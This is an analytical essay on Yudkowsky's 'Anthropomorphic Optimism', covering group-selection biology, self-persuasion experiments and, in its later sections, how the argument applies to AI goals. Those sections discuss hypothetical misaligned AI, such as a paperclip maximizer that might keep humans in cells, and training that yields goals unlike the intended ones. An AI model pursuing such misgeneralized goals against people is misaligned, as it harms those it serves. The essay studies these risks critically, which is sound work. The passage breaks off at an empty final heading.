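# Yudkowsky's "Anthropomorphic Optimism" and the error of expecting optimizers to act like humans

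## What does "Anthropomorphic Optimism" argue?

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. It was published on 4 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment. The essay argues that people tend to mispredict what a non-human process will produce because they ask what they themselves would want from it, then find reasons why it must produce that. Yudkowsky's main example is that several mid-twentieth-century biologists expected predators to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. When a later experimenter selected groups of insects for small numbers, the insects ate each other's young.

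The essay exists in two versions that make the same argument. The original blog post, now on the forum LessWrong, names the biologists and explains their theory. The edited version in Yudkowsky's later book of collected posts, available on the site Read the Sequences, omits the names, the theory and a passage in which an imagined reader protests that nobody could have known the result in advance. It adds a footnote to the experiment instead. Someone who reads only the book sees the biologists' conclusion without the mechanism they proposed for it, which makes them look more foolish than they were.

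Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean anything that searches among possibilities and reliably produces ones that rank high by some criterion. The ranking, from worst outcome to best, is a preference ordering. Examples of optimization processes include a brain planning a meal, the training of an AI system, and natural selection. Natural selection works without foresight. Mutations arise, and the variants whose carriers leave more descendants become common.

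The biologists were group selectionists, meaning that they explained traits by the survival of whole groups. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a November 2007 post, Yudkowsky names Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among those who thought predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that if foxes lived in separate groups, a group that bred without limit would eat all its rabbits and collapse, while a group that held back would last and send colonists into the emptied territory. Over time, genes for restraint would spread through the species. Yudkowsky concludes that no evidence ever supported the theory, and that selection between groups could almost never outweigh the advantage an individual fox gains by breeding without limit.

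### The argument

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that the brain skips most of the possible solutions to a problem without considering them. Any real problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, nearly all of them terrible, and a brain that inspected each one would never finish. A tribe facing a shortage could decide to hop everywhere on one leg, but nobody has to argue against this because nobody proposes it. People think only of plans that seem promising, such as an agreement that each couple will have only one child until the shortage is over. Yudkowsky claims they would not even think of a plan in which every couple has as many children as possible and then hunts and eats other people's children, especially the girls.

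A commenter called tlhonmey doubted that people fail to think of repellent options, and pointed to *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's satire about eating the children of the poor. Perhaps people think of many such options and drop them without remark. The option is missing from the forecast either way, so this makes little difference to the prediction, but it does affect how to correct the error. People who discard bad options could learn to write them down first, while people who never generate them need another way of searching.

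An option ranks high or low only relative to a particular optimization process, and a different process can rank the same options in reverse. Yudkowsky compares two gene variants, one that makes its carriers breed at full rate and eat their neighbours' daughters, and one that makes its carriers hold back for the common good. He says the first would rapidly replace the second. The two also look about equally simple as mutations, so he sees no reason why the restrained one should appear first.

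Yudkowsky then imagines a biologist who commits the fallacy openly, arguing that evolution will make predators restrain themselves because that is how the biologist would design them. The flaw is obvious, but Yudkowsky observes that pointing it out rarely makes the speaker withdraw the conclusion, a pattern he says he has also seen in conversations about AI. Instead, the speaker offers a reason why evolution would do the same thing by its own, quite different standards. Yudkowsky compares this to keeping the conclusion on the bottom line of a page while erasing the reasons above it and writing in new ones. He thinks the theory of fox colonists is an argument of this kind, as wrong as the open version and much harder to see through.

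The new reasons might persuade a human opponent, since people sometimes change course when they hear an argument. Natural selection has no mechanism for responding to arguments, so even an ingenious case that restraint would be better for the foxes has no effect on which genes spread.

Yudkowsky then generalizes to optimism of every kind. An optimist ranks the possible outcomes by preference and somehow ends up predicting one near the top. The forecast fails because the process that produces the outcome doesn't depend on the optimist's ranking.

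Some of this argument is a matter of logic. Rank is relative, and arguments cannot move a thing that has no capacity to respond to them. It also follows that if a person's preferences neither help cause an outcome nor share a cause with it, her liking the outcome is no evidence that it will happen. Whether those conditions hold has to be checked case by case, because natural selection also produced human preferences, and what people want sometimes coincides with what selection favours. For example, parents want their children to live, and selection has favoured parental care in a great many animals.

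The argument is also weaker than the essay's tone suggests. It removes one reason to expect restraint in foxes but gives no reason to expect the opposite. Yudkowsky goes further when he writes that the rationalizations along the way are "probably not so relevant as one might fondly believe", which seems hasty. The fox theory described a mechanism that could be correct whatever wish led someone to think of it, and it could be refuted only on biological grounds.

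The rest of the argument consists of psychological claims: brains skip the options they would rank low, people find new arguments for a conclusion after the old ones fail, and this happened to Wynne-Edwards and his colleagues. Yudkowsky offers no letters, drafts or quotations to support the last claim, and he invented the biologist who speaks in the essay. One commenter, Marcio Baraco, complained that Yudkowsky was predicting the theory's downfall after the fact. The complaint has some merit, because Yudkowsky already knew about the cannibal insects when he explained why the group selectionists had failed to think of them.

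Another commenter, Lara Foster, found the essay terrifying because it seemed to imply that everyone's reasoning was tainted. Yudkowsky replied that bridges somehow stay up. He recommended looking for mathematics that yields precise predictions and discarding arguments that are merely hopeful.

### Why the error would come naturally

In an earlier post, *Fake Optimization Criteria*, Yudkowsky offers an explanation for why intelligent people do this. He argues that people can make almost any goal appear to require almost any policy. For example, an inquisitor can explain why God's infinite love for His children requires burning some of them. Yudkowsky traces this skill to tribal politics, arguing that we descend from people who persuaded their tribe that its own good required executing their rival.

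This is hard to catch in people because their motives are so mixed, and the world so complicated, that nobody can work out exactly what a stated goal recommends and compare that with what its advocate says it recommends. Yudkowsky wanted an example where the criterion is known and neither politics nor kindness has influenced the result, and natural selection was the best he could find. He notes that selection does not maximize reproductive success, but says that no other criterion shaped its output. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he adds that he also wrote about evolution because some familiarity with it would help readers set aside human assumptions when they tried to picture non-human optimizers.

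*Anthropomorphic Optimism* also claims that we evolved to honestly believe other people's goals require them to do things our way, because people argue more persuasively for what they honestly believe. On this view, the group selectionists were sincere. They applied to natural selection an instinct that had evolved for persuading other people.

In 2008, a reader writing as Hopefully Anonymous was not sure that honest believers usually have the advantage in persuasion. Another reader, Michael Vassar, asked for evidence and said that the psychology of deception suggested the opposite, since most people are about as accurate as chance at detecting lies. If most people can't spot a liar, there is little to gain from believing one's own story. Yudkowsky replied to other points in the thread but not to this one.

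Vassar was right about lie detection. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled studies with 24,483 judges and found that people tell lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies. But sincerity could also help speakers by making them sound more confident, and experimenters have since studied that directly.

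Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele ran the most careful test, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing an "employer", face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Next, everyone privately estimated the chance that they had done so, and was paid for accuracy. The true chance averages 50%. People with nobody to persuade gave an average estimate of 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade an employer gave 62.0%. The gap loses statistical significance if one unusually modest participant is excluded. In a second experiment with 400 people, however, the gap was larger, with averages of 54.4% and 60.8%.

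The experimenters also tested whether the extra confidence helps. They gave each contestant a hint about the result that was wrong one time in four, so that luck alone made some people more confident than others who had performed equally well. The contestants then sat opposite the employers and said one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point. About half of that increase came through the number the contestant stated and the rest through manner. Confidence brought no measurable benefit with employers who had taken a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, but a fault in the randomization makes those sessions hard to interpret.

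Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when people had to persuade others in writing that they had performed well. Those who expected to do this overrated themselves more and sought flattering feedback, and their added confidence made them more persuasive. The initial rise in confidence was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The evidence so far concerns vanity about a test score, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about policies. A field study by Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*, comes closer. It surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random fifteen minutes before the speeches. A team might have to attack or defend freedom of movement in the European Union. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side or the other were true.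 They also rated the strength of a side's case by estimating its chances of winning in the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference. On a scale of 100, the two sides had moved 7.2 points apart on the facts and 5.9 points apart on the strength of the case. Neither an hour of listening to the opposition nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy reliably closed either gap. More experienced debaters showed about half the bias on the facts but just as much on the strength of the case.

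The evidence therefore supports the first part of Yudkowsky's claim, that people's sincere beliefs drift towards a position they are given to argue. The drift is modest, at least after 15 minutes. Across all their measures, Schwardmann and colleagues put it at 21% of the average effect in laboratory studies. It is less clear whether the drift helps debaters persuade. Those whose beliefs suited the side they drew scored slightly higher with the judges, but the result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call it only indicative.

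The evolutionary part is still a conjecture. Natural selection may have favoured self-persuasion because it helps people persuade others, or self-persuasion may be a side effect of preparing a case. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they seem to have forgotten that they had searched on only one side when they judged the question. Schwardmann and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports a related doubt from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

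None of these experiments tests exactly what Yudkowsky describes, a sincere belief that somebody else's goals require one's own favourite policy. And nobody assigned Wynne-Edwards a side to defend. The evidence makes the story about the group selectionists plausible but doesn't show that it is true. The essay's main argument doesn't depend on that story, because forecasting by preference is a mistake whether people do it from an evolved instinct, from habit, or because they looked for reasons on only one side.

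### Whose preferences?

A commenter named J Thomas disputed the tribe example. He wrote that human groups short of resources did find the other approach. They enslaved their neighbours, made them work to feed the masters' children, kept them from raising children of their own, and castrated the men if necessary. He added that they left deformed or surplus infants outside to die. He counted China's birth limits as the exception, and suggested that China had to spread the burden because officially it had no outsiders to enslave. He guessed that Yudkowsky had not thought of any of this because he was a good man who assumed that people in general would look for what is fair to everyone, and so had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings."

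Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of eating the girls. He had said that the idea would not occur to *you*, the reader, and had not occurred to the group selectionists. Anthropomorphism, he added, "can just as easily be 1st-World-o-morphism and usually is."

Yudkowsky's reply works, but it weakens his claim that the brain searches for solutions high in its "innate" preference ordering. If a reader in a rich country and a slave-raiding chief get different answers from their searches, much of the ordering cannot be innate, and there is no single "what a human would do" for a person to project onto foxes. The error is then a broader one, in which people predict other minds and processes from the preferences of their own circle. They can make it about other humans as easily as about evolution.

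It also becomes harder to show that the group selectionists made the error, because the preferences that matter are theirs, not a modern reader's. Restraint among foxes sounds like something a decent person would vote for. But Tooby (2023), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, recalls that biologists of the same school explained dominance hierarchies in the same way, saying that weaker animals gave up resources to stronger ones for the good of the species. Few people today would propose that to their own tribe. Perhaps the idea appealed more to biologists of that period, in which case Yudkowsky's diagnosis is still right, but the preferences involved are older ones. Or perhaps they had a theory about the good of the group and accepted its conclusions whether or not they found them pleasant.

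## Does the biology support the example?

Yudkowsky's example depends on two biological claims. The first is that selection between groups is too weak to make wild predators restrain their breeding. The second is that when an experimenter makes it strong enough, something other than restraint evolves. The first claim holds up fairly well, but the second is only partly true, because Wade's beetles did more than Yudkowsky reports.

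### Why restraint is hard to evolve

Suppose some of the foxes in a valley carry a gene that makes them raise fewer cubs. The rabbits they leave uneaten also feed the unrestrained foxes, which raise more cubs. In each generation the restrained foxes make up a smaller share of the valley's foxes, even if the valley is better off for having them. Sinervo (1997), in *Levels of Selection*, adds that individuals reproduce faster than groups die out, so the unrestrained type can take over a group long before the group dies out.

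In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky points out that an animal may have more surviving young by laying four large eggs instead of eight small ones. Individual selection explains that kind of restraint. The group selectionists needed examples of sacrifice, in which animals end up with fewer surviving offspring than they could have had.

A gene for sacrifice can still spread if the benefits fall mainly on other carriers of the gene. Yudkowsky gives the condition as:

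C/B < F_ST

C is the reproductive success an animal loses by holding back, and B is the benefit to the animals around it, measured the same way. F_ST describes how the population is divided. Yudkowsky defines it as the average relatedness between a randomly chosen animal and a randomly chosen neighbour, meaning any fox that gains from another's restraint. If foxes mix completely freely, a neighbour is no more likely to carry the gene than any other fox, so F_ST is zero and no benefit is large enough.

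In an example with invented numbers, restraint lowers a fox's fitness by 0.1 and raises its neighbours' by 0.5. C/B is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the gene for restraint spreads only if F_ST exceeds 0.2. If F_ST is 0.3, carriers get back 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 through neighbours who share the gene, more than the 0.1 they lose. If F_ST is 0.05, they get back only 0.025 and the gene dies out. Half-siblings have a relatedness of 0.25 and first cousins 0.125, so in this example the average neighbour would have to be a good deal more closely related than a first cousin.

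Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3% and all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish groups. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the dead. Both types persist under these conditions. If the group size doubles to 50, or the fitness loss doubles to 6%, the selfish type takes over completely. If the benefit halves, the selfish type takes over or becomes a large majority. These changes have similar effects because doubling the fitness loss or halving the benefit doubles the left side of the inequality, while larger groups reduce the right side, since their members are less closely related on average. Once the fitness loss exceeds 10%, altruism can persist only in groups of about five members.

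Yudkowsky thinks it implausible that fox populations meet such conditions, but he has no measurements of how many offspring a fox would lose by restraining its breeding or how closely related it is to its neighbours. He says that observation did more than mathematics to settle the dispute, since the predators did not restrain their breeding and predator populations crash all the time. He admits that he has forgotten which species the dispute was about, and he cites no field study.

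Selection between groups can matter in nature under the right conditions. Sinervo describes a gene variant in mice, the t-allele. In males with one copy, 85 to 95% of sperm carry it, instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that the variant should reach a frequency of 70%, but its frequency in real populations was 36%. This is probably because the mice live in small groups, usually with two males, and sometimes both are sterile. The group then dies out, along with its copies of the variant. A group of foxes that overbreeds is much less certain to suffer for it, and its members may be able to move to the next valley.

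### What Wade's beetles did

Michael Wade tested group selection directly with red flour beetles in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976). He counted the adults in each population every 37 days. In one treatment, he started the next set of populations from those with the most adults, and in another, from those with the fewest. He also kept a control series in which he did not choose between populations, to see what selection among individuals did on its own.

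The control populations fell from over 200 adults to near 50. After nine rounds of selection, the high lines averaged 178 adults and the low lines 20, according to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

The decline in the controls matters for Yudkowsky's example because nobody was selecting for small populations there, and Wade attributed it to selection among individuals. Cannibalism probably contributed, since Goldsby and colleagues note that it would give a beetle an advantage over others in its group while shrinking the group. If so, choosing the smallest populations selected for something that individual selection already favoured. The high lines were the harder test, because Wade was selecting against the trend. They ended with more than three times as many adults as the controls.

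Yudkowsky describes only the low lines. He says that the insects did not restrain their breeding and that the adults instead "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae." He adds that "of course" selecting for small populations would produce this.

Wade's results were messier. He attributed the differences between treatments partly to changes in fecundity (how many eggs the beetles laid), developmental time, body weight and cannibalism. Taken together, the low populations laid at least as many eggs as the controls, and their adults ate eggs and larvae at lower rates. Neither finding helps explain why these populations had so few beetles, and Wade called the result unexpected.

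Wade found an explanation by looking at the low populations one at a time. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, some took longer to develop, and some laid fewer eggs. The low populations differed significantly from one another on five of the nine traits he measured. He concluded that "there are many ways to achieve low population size."

To answer Yudkowsky's question, some of the beetles did restrain their breeding, at least in the sense that they laid fewer eggs than the controls, while others ate the young. Goldsby and colleagues summarize Wade's work more simply, reporting less cannibalism in lines selected for large populations and more in lines selected for small ones. Their summary is closer to Yudkowsky's version than the averages in the 1976 paper are, but it still doesn't show that cannibalism was the only response.

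Nothing in the 1976 paper appears to support the detail about female larvae. Wade measured the sex ratio. If adults in some low populations had been selectively eating females, the ratio in those populations should have differed from the rest, but it doesn't seem to have. Yudkowsky may have reasoned that killing females is the most efficient way to hold numbers down, or he may have misremembered which beetles ate which. When Flinn and Campbell measured egg cannibalism in the same species over four days, larvae ate twelve eggs, adult females seven and adult males two.

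Flinn and Campbell also describe cannibalism as a very important influence on the beetle's numbers in general. Wade's selection could make cannibalism more or less common, but the beetles already practiced it. They were therefore an easy species in which to get this result, and a species that seldom eats its young might have responded differently.

Like Yudkowsky, Sinervo makes this experiment sound neater than it was. He tells his students that Wade selected groups for keeping up a high output when crowded and succeeded in altering their "self-limiting capabilities". In that version, the result comes close to vindicating the group selectionists.

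Neither version deals with a more basic difference between the beetles and the foxes. Wade selected directly for small numbers, whereas in the fox theory small numbers matter only because they save the rabbits and let the group send out colonists. Flour doesn't breed, so beetles that ate less of it could not leave more for their descendants. Wade's smallest populations founded new ones only because he chose them. A group of 20 animals would usually send out fewer colonists than a group of 178, so in that respect his high lines resemble successful fox groups more than his low lines do.

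Cannibalism might still have helped the foxes, because a group that ate some of its cubs would have fewer foxes to feed and might survive years when rabbits were scarce. Yudkowsky is right that anyone listing ways to avoid famine should have considered it. But we can't tell from the experiment whether selection for surviving famine would favour eating cubs, having fewer of them, or something else.

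### How well does group selection work?

Biologists who run group selection experiments consider it a stronger force than Yudkowsky's post does, which leaves the impression that it is very weak but can be imposed by an experimenter through extreme measures. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists twelve laboratory studies, on subjects including beetles, rats, chickens, a small cress plant and communities of microbes. Every study found a significant response to selection between groups, and the responses were always larger than the classical models predict.

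Part of the reason is that many early models assumed that members of successful groups would mix before forming new ones, which wipes out the differences between groups every generation. Wade kept the descendants of each successful population together, so differences could accumulate. The models also assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait, regardless of which other genes or animals are around.

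Charles Goodnight tested the second assumption with communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for traits such as the population size of one species, and the communities responded. When he separated the two species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. He then paired each selected species with a strain of the other that had not been through the experiment. The differences in emigration rate came back, but the differences in population size did not. The population size differences depended on how two particular strains affected each other, and selection among the individuals of one species cannot act on that relationship.

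Yudkowsky's inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for animals to help their relatives, with relatedness in place of F_ST. Goodnight argues that the term on the right measures how much of the variation in a population lies between groups, and that relatedness is only one source of it. Shared parasites, shared culture, or punishment of nonconformists can also make the members of a group alike. To predict what will evolve, he replaces the term with a ratio, how strongly groups inherit the trait divided by how strongly individuals inherit it. This ratio can be greater than 1, in which case altruism can spread even when selection against it within groups is stronger than selection for it between groups.

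So the threshold of 0.2 in the fox illustration depends on gene effects simply adding up and on nobody enforcing restraint. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he writes that evolved enforcement would "change the game entirely", though he adds that the original theory didn't include any. That seems a fair reply for foxes, unless somebody can show that they enforce limits on one another's litters.

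The best-known practical success of group selection involves hens. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family. One-year mortality among the selected hens in group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. In a companion paper of the same main title, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) describe the selected hens as also more productive, with less feather loss, which suggests that they pecked one another less.

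These hens are strong evidence that selecting groups doesn't have to produce something horrible. They are weaker evidence for the fox theory. Each cage held the daughters of one father, so the hens were at least half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25 or more, and a breeder removed the failed families completely. In wild foxes, both conditions would have to arise without a breeder.

Restraint in breeding has also evolved under group selection, at least in computer experiments. Goldsby and colleagues studied self-replicating programs that lived in groups and competed for space. A program gained most by specializing in the highest-reward task of five, but the researchers copied the groups that performed the widest variety of tasks. In groups containing several lineages, programs that performed the highest-reward tasks evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let the others survive.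 Groups performed an average of 4.5 of the five tasks when no offspring moved between groups, 3.0 when 5% moved, and about 2 when 20% moved.

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr, one of the same researchers, published an experiment with other colleagues that is a closer parallel to the foxes. They grew bacteria in many small wells with a virus that kills them, so a virus that spread too aggressively could exhaust its prey. The viruses evolved to be more restrained when they could migrate only between neighbouring wells than when they could travel anywhere. This is the mechanism the group selectionists proposed, working in a living system, and it depended on the population structure that critics said it would need.

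It is harder to say whether anything similar happens often in the wild. Goodnight describes a field study of jewelweed, a wild plant, in which neighbours mattered only within about 25 centimetres. For one kind of flower, selection on individuals favoured large plants, while selection on neighbourhoods favoured small ones about equally strongly. The study shows selection acting at both levels within a generation, but not that the plants evolved as a result. When Goodnight wrote in 2005, nobody had tested this experimentally in nature.

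*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a 2013 study of quail, lists the conditions that make classical group selection most effective: groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare, and failed groups die out without any survivors joining other groups. It reports that most biologists think these conditions occur together too rarely for group selection to be a probable cause of cooperation, though the debate continues.

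Phil Goetz, who has written against Yudkowsky's position on LessWrong, thinks sceptics of group selection go too far. His post *Group selection update* cites the nightshade family as an example of group selection in nature. A plant that can fertilize itself gains an immediate advantage, because it can leave extra offspring without giving up the chance to fertilize others. Self-fertilizing species also split into new species faster, but they go extinct so much more often that species that can't fertilize themselves win out over the long run.

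A commenter objected that it was selection between species, which is much less controversial. Species exchange few or no genes, so migrants don't erase the differences between them. Between groups of the same species, the commenter argued, about one migrant per generation is enough to make selection mostly ineffective. Goetz replied that many biologists had counted species as groups when they dismissed group selection, and he seems to be right about the history. But the distinction matters a lot for foxes, because foxes from neighbouring groups can breed with each other.

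In a note he added to LessWrong's *Group Selection* page, Goetz makes the narrower complaint that the standard arguments count only against genetic group selection for altruism, but people use them to dismiss other kinds, such as the spread of religions that hold groups together. That seems right, but it doesn't support Wynne-Edwards's theory, which was about genetic group selection for altruism.

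Even Goodnight, who has spent much of his career showing that group selection works, doesn't defend Wynne-Edwards's explanation of how animals appear to regulate their own numbers. He lists it among the "dismal failures" of a method that starts from an existing trait and looks for a plausible story about how it evolved. He warns that there are always several such stories and no guarantee that evolution followed the most plausible one.

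### Which part survives?

The biology supports rejecting the fox theory. Its defenders proposed a mechanism that can work but had no good reason to think that wild predators met its conditions, and one of group selection's strongest advocates agrees that the explanation failed. Yudkowsky's claim that the conditions are demanding also holds for foxes, though the laboratory work shows that his inequality is too simple to settle every case.

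Yudkowsky's account of the beetles needs more correction. It should drop the mention of female larvae and the words "of course". Cannibalism was one of several responses, and laying fewer eggs was another, so the group selectionists had thought of a real way for a population to stay small. Their mistake was to treat it as the only way, or at least to stop looking once they had found it.

With those corrections, the experiment arguably illustrates Yudkowsky's main point better than his own version does. Wade ranked populations only by their number of adults. A population that ate its young and one that laid fewer eggs could therefore rank equally, although most people would rank them far apart. Laying fewer eggs was a possible outcome, but the fact that people find it more pleasant did not make it more likely.

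The biology doesn't support the impression that a non-human process will tend to choose whatever people find repellent. Wade's high lines had to keep more of their young alive to be selected, and members of Muir's families had to stop killing each other. In both cases, cruelty interfered with what the breeder was selecting for.

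## How has the argument been used about the goals of AI?

Near the end of his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky remarks that "there's a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI." He calls an AI Friendly if it reliably benefits people. An unfriendly one may harm them without any ill will. He soon made this subtext explicit in a follow-up post about a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

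### Would an AI keep people for their ideas?

Various people had insisted to Yudkowsky that even a machine like this would treat humans well for reasons of its own. One suggestion was that it would keep humans around because diversity is important to creativity and humans would offer a different point of view.

Yudkowsky thinks the speaker starts by wanting humanity to survive, then looks for a reason that a paperclip maximizer could accept. Creativity is a sensible candidate, since new ideas might well lead to more paperclips.

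Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine would keep people for their different point of view, and asks how they would live. It could give them nice houses with air conditioning, or it could keep them in tiny cells on life support, with electric shocks for anyone who didn't produce enough interesting ideas that day. Either way, it would get that point of view. Yudkowsky expects the speaker to answer that people are more productive when they are happy, which is one more reason found for the same conclusion.

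Yudkowsky also doubts the premise that humans would be a good source of diversity for the machine. The speaker stops searching after finding one argument for keeping humans alive, whereas the machine would keep looking for a better use of the same resources. Six billion human brains are so similar that they provide little diversity, and the machine might get more from twenty people whose brains it randomly disturbed.

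Yudkowsky also calculates the odds of getting a good outcome by chance. Suppose a good outcome takes 10 bits to specify, meaning that ten yes-or-no questions must all come out the right way. If the process has nothing to do with what people want, and each answer is equally likely, the chance of a good outcome is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Each further yes-or-no requirement, such as decent living conditions, halves that chance.

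The figure illustrates the reasoning and doesn't measure a risk. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a good future, and the answers may not be independent, since a machine that kept people alive for their ideas would presumably also feed them. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the process is unrelated to human wishes. One commenter observed that companies pursue profit, not niceness, but still seem to produce a lot of nice results. Yudkowsky agreed that human preferences enter the market as demand, which helps explain why it produces air-conditioned houses instead of tiny cells.

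Another commenter said that Yudkowsky still needed to argue that AI would be especially unlike us. He replied that a Friendly AI would resemble us in its goals, because people would have succeeded in shaping it. His rule against starting from the outcome you want applies when you don't control the outcome, and he acknowledged that there are cases of partial control. This is a large exception, because people build AI systems but not foxes. The argument gives developers a reason not to rely on luck, but it doesn't show whether a serious attempt to give an AI good goals would succeed.

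### The argument before and after 2008

Yudkowsky was warning against anthropomorphism years before "Anthropomorphic Optimism", at first mainly in response to people's fears about AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design proposal, Yudkowsky (2001) asks what would happen if you punched an AI in the nose. People hit back by instinct, because in our evolutionary past those who retaliated were less likely to be hit again. A young AI with no such past might conclude only that it should avoid standing there next time. Similarly, if a technophobe removed one of the 512 gigabytes of memory that a traffic-control AI needed, the AI could work out that it would now model congestion less well, but it would have no built-in reason to take this personally.

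The book also describes a conversation Yudkowsky kept having, in which someone worries that an AI will develop a human drive. He answers that complex instincts evolve under particular pressures and don't simply appear in source code. The other person says that the drive would be useful, so the AI will adopt it anyway. When Yudkowsky says that the AI could do the useful thing without the instinct, the other person says that an instinct is more efficient, so the AI will give itself one. Like the imaginary biologist of 2008, this person keeps finding new reasons for the same conclusion. But this person dreads the conclusion, so wishful thinking cannot be the only source of the error.

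In 2001, Yudkowsky used individual selection as his evolutionary example. He argued that it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves, and that a designed mind need not have such goals. He mentioned group selection only in a footnote, as a rare case that he tried to look out for.

In a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) describes the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake," the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument omits whether the superintelligence would want to build them. Pessimists and optimists make the same omission when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity, or save millions of lives, because it could.

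The chapter also mentions the biologists, but only as people who expected "all sorts of nice things" from natural selection. It leaves out group selection and the beetles. Yudkowsky pairs the biologists with the illustrators of old science fiction magazines, who drew giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. If someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that the insect would discover how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like softness, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

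He also cites evidence, which the 2008 essay does not. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still treated Uncomp as strongly humanlike, though less so than another group treated God in otherwise identical stories. This supports the claim that people humanize other minds without meaning to, but it doesn't show that they do so out of hope, because they projected human limits, such as being in one place at a time.

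Yudkowsky's later works rely on a different evolutionary example, the human mind, to support a separate argument. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, points out that humans don't explicitly pursue what natural selection selected them for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, uses the human taste for sweetness. Selection favoured that taste because sweet foods supply energy, and people now satisfy it with sucralose, which supplies almost none. The book still makes the older argument when it discusses whether an AI would find people useful, and concludes that happy, free humans are rarely the most efficient means to some other end.

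### When training produces a different goal

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes how forecasters mispredict an optimizer when they consult their own wishes. The argument from human evolution concerns what optimizers produce, and is that training for one goal can produce a mind that pursues another. The usual example is contraception, which humans use even though evolution selected for reproduction.

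Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, counting copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 post, Yudkowsky asks why selection gave humans any motive other than maximising it. Part of the answer is that no ancestral brain could have represented that goal. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and inclusive fitness is a subtler idea. Humans instead evolved desires, such as those for sex and rich food, that usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. When conditions changed, people kept the desires and invented contraception. Learning about evolution has not made most people want as many descendants as possible.

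Both arguments use evolution to warn about AI, but they describe different mistakes. When Wade selected for small beetle populations, he got them, and the result would disappoint only an observer who had hoped for something gentler. People who use contraception, however, fall short by the standard of natural selection. Even an observer with no hopes could mispredict their behavior by assuming that a process that favors leaving descendants must produce creatures that want descendants.

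This complicates the advice in Yudkowsky's follow-up post, which was to forget human goals and think only about the paperclips. The advice works if the machine's goal is to make paperclips. If training for paperclips can produce a machine with a different goal, its makers can't predict its behaviour from the training goal either. Yudkowsky himself once expected an AI's goal to match what it was trained for. In 2001 he discussed breeding AIs by their scores on problem-solving tests, and thought that even if their goals could mutate, the likely result was an AI whose ultimate goal was to solve the problem in front of it. By 2022 he held that optimizing for even a very exact and simple target doesn't produce a mind that aims at that target.

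Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is a poor guide to the goals of AI. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he argues that human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of current machine learning. He thinks AI training should be compared with what one person learns in a lifetime. Evolution only sets up that learning, including the brain circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and doesn't intervene afterward. Developers, by contrast, can withdraw a reward given for the wrong thing or supply new experiences to correct a bad habit. On this view, someone who grows up with contraception has been trained afresh in that environment, with nobody supervising, rather than trained in an older environment and then moved to a new one.

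Reviewers of the 2025 book raised similar objections. The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that developers can observe an AI in many environments, including some they design to provoke bad behaviour, and can shape it much more finely than natural selection shaped humans.

A reader of Pope's work replied that supervision helps only if something notices the mistake, and nothing in a person's brain registers that ice cream is the wrong thing to reward. Yudkowsky's own answer, which he argues in *AGI Ruin*, is that a powerful AI working in dangerous domains will meet problems unlike those in its training, so training alone can't make it safe. In the version on the website of MIRI, his research institute, he writes that human science could solve any difficulty on the list given 100 years and unlimited retries, but he fears that the first critical try has to work.

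That concession narrows the dispute to whether corrections that developers make to weaker systems will hold in stronger ones. The example of evolution can't settle this, because evolution never inspected its results or tried to correct them. Contraception is enough to prove that an optimizer can produce a capable mind that doesn't share its criterion. But Pope seems right that we can learn little from the analogy about how often this would happen to developers who are watching for it.

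### Is the fear itself anthropomorphic?

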